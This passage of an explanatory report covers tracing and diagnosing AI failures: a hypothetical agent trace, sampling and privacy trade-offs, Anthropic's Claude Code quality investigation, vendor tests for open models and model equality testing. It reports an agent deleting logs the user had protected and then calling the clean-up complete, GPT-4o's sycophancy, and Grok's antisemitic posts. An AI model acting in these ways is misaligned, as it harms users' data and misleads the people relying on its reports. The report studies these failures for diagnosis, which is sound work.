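| D: chat | 6–38 | 93,400 → 1,100 | The input contains the instruction; the output is a summary without it |
| E: chat | 38–41 | 3,900 → 60 | The input contains the summary and no mention of March |
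| F: execute_tool delete_files | 41–47 | | The arguments select every log from before 10 May |
| G: chat | 47–49 | 4,000 → 30 | The output reports that the clean-up is complete |

Spans B to G are all children of A, and none has an error. With default settings, an investigator would see the names, times, token counts and finish reasons. The clue is the fall from 93,400 input tokens in D to 3,900 in E, just before the deletion. This suggests that the harness discarded most of the history, but doesn't show which part mattered. D is the call that summarised the history, but it looks like any other model call unless the harness's developer adds a label, because the operation names that OpenTelemetry published before the June move include none for summarising a history.

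With content capture on, the investigator can see where the instruction was lost. It is in D's input but not in D's output, so the summary left it out. If D's output had included the instruction but E's input had not, the harness would have lost it while building the next prompt. If E's input had included it, the investigator would have to consider the model and everything between the harness and the model.

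Several ordinary settings could have hidden this evidence. Some programs don't trace by default. Anthropic says Claude Code's tracing, still in beta, requires turning on two settings. Fiddler, whose monitoring service reads these traces, warns that they leave out the model's responses and the inputs and outputs of tools, which here would be the text of the summary and the arguments of the deletion. Tracing software may also truncate long messages, and D's input would be cut first. When the provider writes the summary, as OpenAI's compaction service does for Codex, the harness can record it only as an encrypted item.

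### Which traces survive

Storing every trace is expensive, so busy services keep a sample. The first production version of Dapper recorded about one request in 1,024.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 fails and a service keeps 1% of its traces at random. Out of a million requests, 100 fail, and the service keeps about 10,000 traces, of which one on average is a failure. The chance that it keeps no failing trace at all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of keeping at least one, it would need to keep about 3% of all traces. One failing trace is too few to show whether the failures have anything in common. If a customer complains about a particular request, the chance that the service kept its trace is 1%.

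This calculation assumes head sampling, in which the first service decides whether to keep a trace when the request arrives. The flags field of traceparent carries that decision to the other services. If three services instead each sampled 1% of requests independently, all three would keep the trace for only one request in a million.

A head sampler decides whether to keep a trace when the trace starts, so it can use only the information available then. OpenTelemetry recommends that tracing software supply five fields at that point: the type of operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. A developer could use them to keep more traces from a newly released model. The returned model, the finish reason and any error are available too late to affect the decision.

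Tail sampling waits until the outcome is known before deciding whether to keep a trace. The service could keep all 100 failures and 1% of the successes, about 10,100 traces. This uses 1% more storage and keeps 100 times as many failing traces. However, every service must produce and send all its spans, and a program must hold them in memory until it decides. That program also needs a time limit. The tail sampler in OpenTelemetry's Collector, which receives and forwards monitoring data, waits 30 seconds from the first span of a trace by default. In the log-cleaning run, it would probably decide before the agent deleted anything. Agents often work for many minutes, so a developer who keeps the default will lose the later evidence for many of their runs.

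A rule that selects runs with errors would miss the log-cleaning run even after a longer wait, because that run recorded no errors. Tail sampling works well when something in the system detects the failure, but a silent error goes undetected. A developer can instead keep every run with certain features, such as a deletion or a sharp fall in input tokens, but this requires guessing in advance what might go wrong.

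Developers can also keep the text of prompts and answers separate from the trace. If tracing software lets a developer's own code handle this text, under the conventions it should call that code for every request, whether or not the request is sampled. An investigator might then find the text of a conversation whose timing data were not kept.

### What it costs to keep the text

Google's engineers left message contents out of Dapper by default for security and privacy reasons. OpenTelemetry has moved towards the same position. An earlier version of its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* let tracing software capture prompts and answers as long as users could turn this off. Under the current rule, software should not capture them unless someone turns capture on.

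People type medical details, passwords and trade secrets into prompts, and an agent may read many more from files. A company's monitoring system often has looser access controls than its customer database, as Holloran notes, so copying prompts into it can expose this information to far more employees. Recording every input also takes a lot of storage, because each model call resends the history. If a session has 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the last prompt contains 100,000 tokens, but the inputs total 2.55 million.

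OpenTelemetry suggests attaching content to spans mainly in settings such as pre-production testing, where the volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, it recommends storing the text separately, with its own access controls, and recording only a reference in the span. An investigator can then open one conversation without every engineer having access to all of them. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector for Office agents* describes another arrangement, available to some business customers, in which its agents in office software send prompts, model calls and tool runs to a collector that the customer controls. The customer decides how long to keep the data.

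Companies can also remove sensitive text on the way to storage, and Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) includes this step in its setup. Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* mentions the option of storing hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. If the harness and the gateway both recorded a hash of every message, an investigator could see, without reading any messages, that one had disappeared between them. Hashes would help little with the March instruction, because a summary changes the wording, and therefore the hash, even when it keeps the meaning.

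For an agent that can delete files or send money, storing the full content of its traces separately for at least a few weeks seems worthwhile, because a month-old complaint is hard to investigate from token counts. For a chatbot that discusses users' health and has no tools, the drawbacks seem to outweigh the benefits, since its text is more sensitive and its mistakes leave fewer steps to reconstruct.

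### What a trace leaves open

A chat span normally describes a model call from the caller's side, so that one span covers everything the provider does during the call, including running safeguards and parsing tool calls. Anthropic began to offer traces from its own side in October 2026, when *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (Anthropic, 2026) announced them for its Messages API, the interface through which developers call its models, and for its hosted agents and development kits. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reported that the feature was in public beta. Traces from a provider would help most in diagnosing wrong answers if they showed when a safeguard had intervened or a parser had altered a tool call. Timings and token counts would add little to what the caller can already record.

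Full content capture can make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In the invoice case, a gateway removed the instruction about the test files after the harness had sent it. A trace from the harness alone would show the instruction in gen_ai.input.messages and then a model response that did not follow it, so a reader would blame the model. To see the deletion, the investigator also needs a span from the gateway that records the text it passed on.

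Even a complete trace shows only the order and content of events. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged a similar limit in Dapper, which could identify the slow part of a system but not always the reason. A request might be slow because it was queued behind requests that belonged to different traces. In the log-cleaning run, the summary dropped the instruction and the agent then broke it, which suggests that the summary caused the failure. But the model might sometimes delete the March files even with the instruction in its context. Whether a person or another model reads the trace, only running E again several times with the instruction restored would show how much difference it made.

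### When layers disagree about health

Each span's status records how the software that wrote it classified an event, and different layers can classify the same event differently. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) examined this problem in Microsoft's Azure cloud. They describe a gray failure as one that affects the applications using a system but that the system's own failure detectors miss. They call this mismatch differential observability.

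In one example, Azure customers rented virtual machines, or simulated computers, that ran in one group of servers and kept their disks in another, connected by a network. When a storage or network problem cut a machine off from its disk, the machine crashed. If the storage and network detectors missed the problem, the only visible failure was among the servers running the machines, so those servers could be blamed. Teams responsible for different parts of the system sometimes blamed one another because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

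AI products fail in the same way. *What Is AI Observability?* (Imoh, 2026) describes dashboards on which every service looks healthy because every request has completed, while users receive wrong answers. During the log-cleaning run, the provider returned valid responses, the harness carried out a well-formed tool call, and the file system deleted the files the agent specified. All three would record a success even though the user lost the March logs, because no span in the trace records whether the user considers the run a success.

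Huang and colleagues recommended that failure detectors give more weight to how well a system works for the applications that use it. For AI systems, OpenTelemetry has defined an event, gen_ai.evaluation.result, that attaches a score and an explanation to a trace. A developer could use it to record a customer's complaint or the result of an automatic check, such as a check for missing files that the user had protected. As Wang points out, OpenTelemetry provides a place for the score but doesn't do the evaluation.

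## Company investigations of models that seemed to get worse

Users often complain that a model now does badly the work it did well last month. A single trace cannot show whether they are right, because it covers only one request. The company that runs the model is better placed to investigate because it can compare records from before and after the reported decline, knows what it changed in between, and can undo one change at a time.

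Anthropic investigated such a case in the spring of 2026, after weeks of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code. Users swapped benchmarks and prompts online to work out what had changed, and many blamed the model. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quoted a senior director at the chip maker AMD, who wrote that Claude "has regressed to the point it cannot be trusted" with complex engineering. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and the settings it sent. Anthropic had not changed the weights. The changes also affected Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, and the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

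### Three changes to Claude Code

One change lowered the default effort, a setting that governs how thorough the model is before it treats a task as finished. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that Claude Code sends the effort level with each request, and that the model learned in training how to behave at each level. In Anthropic's example, the same prompt produces about seven times as many tokens at the higher of two levels. A new default can therefore change the answers a great deal while the weights stay the same.

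Claude Code had used high effort by default since the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February. Some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks, so on 4 March the company made it the default and explained the change in a dialog in the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium, and on 7 April the company reversed the decision.

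Another change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see on later turns why it made each edit. Every call resends this history, so Anthropic's servers cache recent prompts to avoid processing them again. After a period of inactivity, the servers discard the cached copy and have to process the whole history again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code. With 900,000 tokens of history, a single message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of a user's allowance.

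Anthropic wanted to make that message cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning from the next request, then go back to sending the full history. It did this by sending the API an instruction to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. Because of the bug, it sent that instruction with every request for the rest of the session.

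Suppose a programmer completes four turns before lunch, each with one block of reasoning (R1 to R4), and comes back 70 minutes later:

| Turn | Reasoning the model should have received | Reasoning it received |
|---|---|---|
| 5, the first after lunch | R4 | R4 |
| 6 | The full history again | R5 |
| 7 | The full history again | R6 |

The model's context still contained its earlier edits and tool calls, but not the reasons for them. If the model had decided in turn 5 to keep an old function because another program still used it, that reason would be missing by turn 7, and the model might delete the function because it looked useless. A message sent while the model was using a tool counted as a new turn, so the model lost even the reasoning behind its current work. Users described forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool.

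The bug probably led to complaints about usage limits as well as quality. A prompt cache can reuse earlier processing only up to the first token where the new prompt differs from the old one. When the bug removed a block of reasoning from the history, the servers had to reprocess everything after that point. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate reports of limits running out faster than expected.

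The last change was an instruction about length. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write more than its predecessor, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt. The line allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Together with other changes to the prompt, it made the agent's code worse. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

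### How the changes looked like one decline

Each row of this table starts on the day when Anthropic made or reversed a change:

| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Clearing bug | Length limit | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium | – | – | Anyone who had not chosen an effort level |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Active | – | The same people, and anyone who resumed a session after an hour's break |
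| 7–9 April | High | Active | – | Anyone who resumed a session after an hour's break |
| 10–15 April | High | – | – | Nobody, on Anthropic's account |
| 16–19 April | High, or higher for Opus 4.7 | – | Active | Potentially every user |

The effort change and the clearing bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the length limit affected those models and Opus 4.7.

Two hypothetical users illustrate the confusion. Ana has always chosen high effort and finishes each session in one sitting, so she notices no problem until 16 April. Ben uses the default effort and leaves sessions open over lunch. His results get worse on 4 March and again on 26 March, improve in two steps in April, and then get worse again. If they compared notes online, they would disagree about when the trouble began and whether it was over. Across thousands of such users, the combined effect looked to Anthropic like "broad,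 inconsistent degradation".

Ben's experiments would have misled him. If he had raised the effort to high on 1 April but continued a session he had left over lunch, the model would still have forgotten things, and he might have ruled out effort as a cause. If he had started a new session to test another change, the clearing bug would have stopped until his next long break, and the change would have seemed to work. The length limit was introduced on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7, so the new model was the obvious suspect. Going back to Opus 4.6 would not have helped, because it had the same limit.

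### What hid the causes and what exposed them

Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Neither its employees' own use of Claude Code nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Many employees were using a version built for testing new features rather than the one customers had.

Two unrelated experiments also made the clearing bug harder to find. One was an internal test of message queuing on the server. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. It caused trouble only after an hour of inactivity, and a test that runs a task straight through presumably would not include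 a pause that long. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The company credits the discovery to users who sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. An example in which the agent forgot its plan after a break pointed to one of the three causes, while a general complaint that the model had become worse was consistent with all of them.

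Anthropic later gave the faulty code changes to its automated review tool. With access to all the relevant code, the tool found the bug when running on Opus 4.7 but not on Opus 4.6. This is encouraging, but the engineers already knew which changes to submit, and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the tool raises on sound code.

Several weeks of testing had not revealed the problem with the length limit. Anthropic found it by running ablations, removing lines from the system prompt one by one and measuring the effect of each with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

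A drop of that size is easy to miss and can easily occur by chance. Suppose a model passes 70% of the 500 tasks in an evaluation. If nothing changes between two independent runs, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points, so the second run will score at least three points lower about 15% of the time. Each run would need nearly 1,900 tasks for a three-point drop to equal two standard errors. Anthropic did not publish the size of its evaluation or a margin of error, and trying many evaluations makes it more likely that one will show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because two models showed the same drop. Since the line was easy to remove, Anthropic had little reason to wait for better evidence.

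The 3% figure covers only the length limit. Anthropic gave no figure for the harm done by the lower effort or the clearing bug, so its report doesn't show how large the overall decline was. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) includes a much higher outside estimate from Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec. He put the fall in Claude's code quality at 47%, based on his team's records of defects, security problems and completed tasks. Without the method behind that estimate, readers can't tell how much of the fall came from each of the three changes or from something else.

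To catch such problems earlier, Anthropic promised to have more employees use the public version, to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every system prompt change, and to introduce risky changes gradually. The last step also helps diagnosis, because the company can compare users who have the change with those who don't yet.

### An analysis from the user's side

Three weeks before Anthropic's report, Stella Laurenzo, the AMD director, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. It drew on an unusually large set of logs, 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April containing 234,760 tool calls. The figures appear in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Ben Vanik posted under his username. Vanik works with Laurenzo on an open-source compiler. The sessions were his, and Claude Opus 4.6 analysed them and wrote the text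 of the post.

| Measure | 30 Jan–12 Feb | 13 Feb–7 March | 8–23 March | 24 March–1 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | – |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | – |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Vanik also wanted to know how much the model was thinking, but during early March the text of its reasoning disappeared from his logs. Each block of reasoning still came with a signature, a string of code that is longer when the reasoning is longer. In the 7,146 blocks for which he had both, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The median length of a reasoning block, estimated from the signatures, was about 2,200 characters up to 8 February, 720 in late February and 600 after 12 March. The analysis attributed the model's decline to reduced thinking, linked it to the hiding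 of the reasoning, and suggested that Anthropic was limiting thinking when its servers were busy.

Cherny replied on 6 April, according to *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, a later blog post by VibeCodeHQ. He said Anthropic had hidden the reasoning from view but had not reduced it. He pointed to two product changes, the lower default effort in March and the introduction of adaptive thinking with Opus 4.6 on 9 February. Adaptive thinking lets the model decide how long to think instead of giving it a fixed budget. Laurenzo answered that no effort setting had fixed the behaviour in her team's tests. When someone asked whether Anthropic knew of any internal change that could explain the regression, Cherny said it did not. The clearing bug was active that day, and Anthropic released the fix four days later.

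The analysis was right that something changed in March and that reduced thinking was part of it. Anthropic's report confirms that the company lowered the default on 4 March, four days before the date Vanik used to divide his data. The doubling of interruptions after 24 March also fits the clearing bug, which Anthropic released two days later, though neither side made that connection.

Vanik's own estimates contradict the claim about hidden reasoning. Most of the fall in thinking came before Anthropic hid any reasoning, and thinking did not fall further once Anthropic had hidden all of it. The two events seemed linked because Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which the analysis does not mention, in the same week that it began to hide the reasoning.

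The evidence for rationing was also weak. If busy servers had caused the decline, the model's reasoning should have been longer outside working hours, but in the later period its median reasoning at those times was about 18% shorter. Some individual hours fit the theory, but the most striking one, 1 a.m., was based on only 13 blocks.

The figures for February are harder to explain. Reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.8 and estimated thinking fell by two thirds before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so those changes can't have caused the drop, though adaptive thinking might have. If Vanik moved to Opus 4.6 when it came out, his baseline also came from a different model. His work had also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time and made 1,498 API requests, and in March he ran five to ten or more across ten projects and made 119,341. The percentages in the table imply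 that the baseline contains only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 14,900 for 8 to 23 March.

The growth in Vanik's work also weakens one of the most widely repeated figures. His script to stop the agent from ending its turn with phrases such as "should I continue?" fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But he added each phrase after a particular incident, and the number of incidents rises with the amount of work. Measures such as reads per edit don't rise just because he did more work, though they can still change when the projects do.

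Cherny also gave evidence of another cause. Posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, he described five transcripts from another user whose sessions had requested high effort every time, which ruled out the new default. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as an API version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little thought, and suggested a setting that turned it off. One user found that this made a huge difference, but the user who had supplied the transcripts still got poor results with it off. Five transcripts are too few to establish whether adaptive thinking was a cause, and Anthropic's report two weeks later did not mention it.

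### Explanations that named other layers

Anthropic's earlier quality problems, in August 2025, came at least partly from the serving stack. According to a status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), a new version of that stack caused about two and a half days of poorer answers from Claude Opus 4.1, with malformed responses and trouble with tool calls in Claude Code. Anthropic went back to the old version. In *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), the company then disclosed two more bugs. One affected a small percentage of requests to Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and the other affected some requests to Sonnet 4, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 from late August. The notice doesn't name the layer for these two, but it lists the API as affected along with Claude Code and the chat app, so the fault was probably in something they shared. In 2026, by contrast, developers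 who used the API without Anthropic's harness were unaffected. Companies that host open models can introduce faults of the same kind, so the same weights may behave differently from host to host.

OpenAI traced a problem with GPT-4o to training. An update in April 2025 had made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that training rewards a model for responses that score well on several signals, and that the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they may have weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its evaluations looked good and users in a small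 trial liked it. Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and the next day it began to restore the previous version. Changing the prompt was the quickest repair, even though the fault was in the weights. Restoring the old version could show that the update was to blame, but not which change within it was responsible, and OpenAI called its account of those changes an early assessment.

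Elon Musk's company xAI has blamed the prompt for two failures of its chatbot Grok on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that the company told users the change had bypassed its code review. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks for 16 hours. Musk at first called it too compliant with users' prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI later blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which had brought back old instructions to mirror the tone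 of posts on X and not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* questioned whether the prompt was the whole cause, since xAI publishes its prompts but little about how it trains its models. Outsiders could test how much the result depended on Grok's training by giving the same instructions to several models.

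### An investigator that owns the layers

Only the companies could have provided some of this evidence. Cherny could look up the effort level on every request in another user's sessions, and Anthropic could test its system prompt line by line. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the new version of GPT-4o had been trained on thumbs-up ratings.

But the company also decides which causes to look for and which to publish. InfoQ noted that Anthropic's report also left out a complaint from Reddit users. They said Claude Code handed parts of a task to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that only its detailed logs showed this. In an automated process, the effect of a weaker model might appear only several tasks later. Readers can't tell from the report whether Anthropic was hiding a cause or had examined the matter and found nothing.

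Companies also have an incentive to blame a bad prompt, because they can replace it in minutes and customers can go on trusting the model. xAI's accounts therefore call for caution, particularly as the company had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February 2025 (The Decoder, 2025). But when users found in July that Grok 4 was looking up Musk's opinions before it answered, xAI said that the underlying model needed a fix (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI's admission about training is more believable because it reflected badly on the company's methods and its decision to release the model.

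A company's motives are harder to establish than the technical cause of a failure. Anthropic says in its report that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had deliberately lowered the default effort, knowing that results would be slightly worse. The assurance is consistent with that change only if "models" means the weights alone, and Claude Code users experience the weights and the effort setting together. Many users suspected that the real reason for the change was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied this to Axios, and also told Nolan, at the magazine Fortune, that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours. The dates and code in the report can't settle the question, because lower effort both speeds up answers and uses less computing power, and either could have been the motive.

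The public account also changed over time. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that Cherny said Anthropic had lowered Claude's effort because users complained that it used too many tokens. Anthropic had fixed the clearing bug by then, but it did not publish its full account until 23 April. Nolan found that by that time many users no longer believed the company, and one doubted that it had fixed all the problems.

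Users can check part of Anthropic's account. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so a proxy can record all traffic between it and Anthropic's servers. Vanik used one to confirm that the servers were no longer sending back the text of the model's reasoning. The same method could have revealed the clearing bug, because the instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning would have appeared in every request after a long break. It could also have revealed the length limit in the system prompt. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that similar instructions were still there after Anthropic announced their removal. Anyone running the current version through a proxy could have tested that claim. Users can't use a proxy to check Anthropic's statement that its serving stack was working normally, because a fault there leaves the request unchanged.

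## Tests of the same model served by different providers

Some developers publish their models' weights, and many companies run them and sell access. Customers can look for faults in a serving stack by comparing these providers. If two of them consistently give different results for the same requests, the cause must be something other than the weights, usually the serving stack.

In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared eleven companies' versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Each version took the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times at high reasoning effort. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the median scores and an update a few days later:

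| Provider | First results | 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | – |

The competition has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Parasail was only one question behind the leaders, and Azure was four behind. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. Anthropic's change to Claude Code in March 2026 had a similar effect, but it was deliberate and made in the harness. Azure's customers had requested high effort, and their own logs would have recorded that request.

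CompactifAI sells compressed models, so its low score doesn't come from the same weights. Nobody had explained Amazon's score when Willison wrote.

Willison wanted a conformance suite, a fixed set of tests that any provider could run to check its installation. Such a suite is harder to build for a language model than for ordinary software because a correct installation can give different answers to the same question. OpenAI had already published a compatibility test for gpt-oss, and another developer was building a more extensive one.

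### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, found that vendors' versions of its open model Kimi K2 differed greatly in how well they called tools. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* warns that customers who choose a vendor by price and speed can overlook these differences, so the company published a test that anyone can run.

EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes a test that sends a vendor a fixed set of conversations with tools available, then compares the replies with a stored record from Moonshot's own service. The two main scores are trigger similarity and schema accuracy. Trigger similarity measures how often the vendor's version calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's service. Schema accuracy is the share of tool calls that have the form the tool's definition requires.

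Moonshot expanded the project in 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had been reporting strange benchmark scores since an earlier model, K2 Thinking. Many of these users had chosen the wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 (a setting that excludes the least probable tokens) whenever the model reasons before answering. But a later benchmark showed a large gap between the official service and a third party's, and further tests found similar gaps at many vendors. Moonshot worried that people would stop trusting open models if they couldn't tell a weak model from a faulty installation.

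The new version has six checks:

| Check | Task | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Requests that test the settings | A service that doesn't enforce the required temperature and other limits |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | A broken image pipeline, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Questions about varied images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025 | Mathematics with very long answers | Bugs in the cache of earlier tokens; damage from quantization |
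| K2VV ToolCall | The original tool-calling test | Missing, unnecessary or malformed tool calls |
| SWE-bench | Complete coding tasks for an agent | Faults that appear only in a full agent run |

Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which saves memory but can make the model less accurate. The loss of accuracy may not appear in short answers, so the AIME check allows nearly 100,000 tokens per answer. A vendor must pass the pre-verification before starting the other checks. Moonshot has not released its SWE-bench check, which depends on a separate sandbox.

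Moonshot published reference scores from its official service of 91.0 on OCRBench, 78.8 on MMMU Pro and 98.4 on AIME 2025, and promised a public leaderboard for vendors. A full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so few customers will repeat it often. Moonshot also gives vendors early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

Moonshot AI competes with the vendors it tests, so it benefits when they score badly. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* cites an independent test by Andon Labs that also found much better tool calling on the official service. Vendors can dispute a bad result by running the published checks themselves, but a vendor that knows the test conversations could also handle them more carefully than other customers' conversations.

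### Why most of Kimi K2's tool calls failed on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how an engineer used the verifier to find specific faults. The engineer ran Kimi K2 on vLLM and sent it the verifier's 4,000 requests. Moonshot's standard and Turbo services had made 1,286 and 1,301 tool calls on these requests, all of them valid. The vLLM installation made 218 valid calls and 30 invalid ones. It answered 3,705 requests with ordinary text, as if the model rarely saw any need for a tool.

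vLLM's chat endpoint uses the model's chat template to convert a list of messages to a prompt, while a lower-level endpoint accepts a finished prompt. To isolate the problem, the engineer applied the template outside vLLM, using the model's own tokenizer software, and sent the result to the lower-level endpoint. Most of the failures disappeared. Since the weights had not changed, the main fault had to be in how vLLM used the template. The lower-level endpoint also bypasses the parser that extracts tool calls, but the parser couldn't have caused the main symptom, because the model had been writing plain text with no tool call to extract.

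Kimi's template adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn only when a parameter called add_generation_prompt is set to true. For security, vLLM passed a template only the parameters that the template's code explicitly declared. Kimi's code accepted this one through a catch-all for extra parameters, so vLLM dropped it without a warning. The prompt ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation instead of answering. vLLM and Kimi's code each worked as their developers intended, but the combination caused the failure. Moonshot declared the parameter by name, and the engineer proposed that vLLM also accept standard parameters through the catch-all.

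With that repaired, the engineer found a problem in conversations that already contained tool calls. An assistant's message that only calls a tool has no text, so its content is an empty string. vLLM converted this string to a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template expected a string and copied the list into the prompt as code:

`[{'type': 'text', 'text': ''}]`

The model therefore received a history in which the assistant seemed to have written this fragment before each call. Moonshot changed the template to accept both forms.

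The remaining fault was in vLLM's parser. Kimi K2 is supposed to identify a call to a search tool with an ID such as `functions.search:2`. To get the tool's name, the parser split the ID at the full stop and read what came after it. Sometimes the model wrote `search:2` instead. The parser then had no full stop to split at, so it raised an error and discarded the whole call, even though the rest was valid.

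According to Moonshot's engineers, the model often made this mistake because it imitated IDs from another system in the conversation history. The official service prevents this by renaming all old IDs before the model reads them. Moonshot recommended that vendors do the same, and the engineer proposed a more tolerant parser. Repairing the prompts had already made the wrong IDs less common.

After the repairs, the installation made about 1,000 valid calls. The post gives the number as 971 in its text and 1,007 in its results table, and doesn't explain the difference. The table's figure is consistent with its other counts, 1,325 attempted calls and 318 invalid ones.

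The engineer found that the model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. This error comes from the model itself, but Moonshot's service prevents it with a component called the Enforcer, which limits token choices so that the model can name only the tools in the request. vLLM had no equivalent when the post appeared.

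The official service's perfect record therefore depends on the weights, the Enforcer and the renaming of IDs together. A vendor could run the published weights correctly and still get only 76% schema accuracy, as this installation did after its repairs. Customers might then blame the vendor for an error that the model also tends to make on Moonshot's servers, where the Enforcer blocks it.

The trigger similarity of 84% is harder to interpret. It combines precision (82% of the installation's tool calls were on requests where the official service also called a tool) and recall (the installation called a tool on 85% of the requests where the official service did). Some disagreement is due to chance, because the model doesn't always make the same choice twice. To know how much, an investigator would need the score that the official service gets when it repeats the test and is compared with its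 own earlier results.

### Checking that the named model is answering

A provider may also run a different model from the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, including a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family and a fine-tuned version of the advertised model. A provider might do this to save money or by mistake. The model name in the response doesn't prove which model ran, because the provider writes it.

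An outsider can compare the text itself. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical problem of deciding whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same character. If both sources run the same model in the same way, an answer from one should resemble the other's answers as closely as it resembles answers from its own source. The test measures the departure from this:

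difference = similarity within the trusted set + similarity within the provider's set − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two trusted answers match in 12 positions on average, two of the provider's answers also match in 12, and a trusted answer matches a provider's answer in 9. The difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6, whereas identical distributions would give about zero. To see whether a difference of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and count how often the difference is at least 6.

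With about ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the published weights, and no audit cost more than a dollar. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The researchers disclose this and say the company did not learn of the results before publication.

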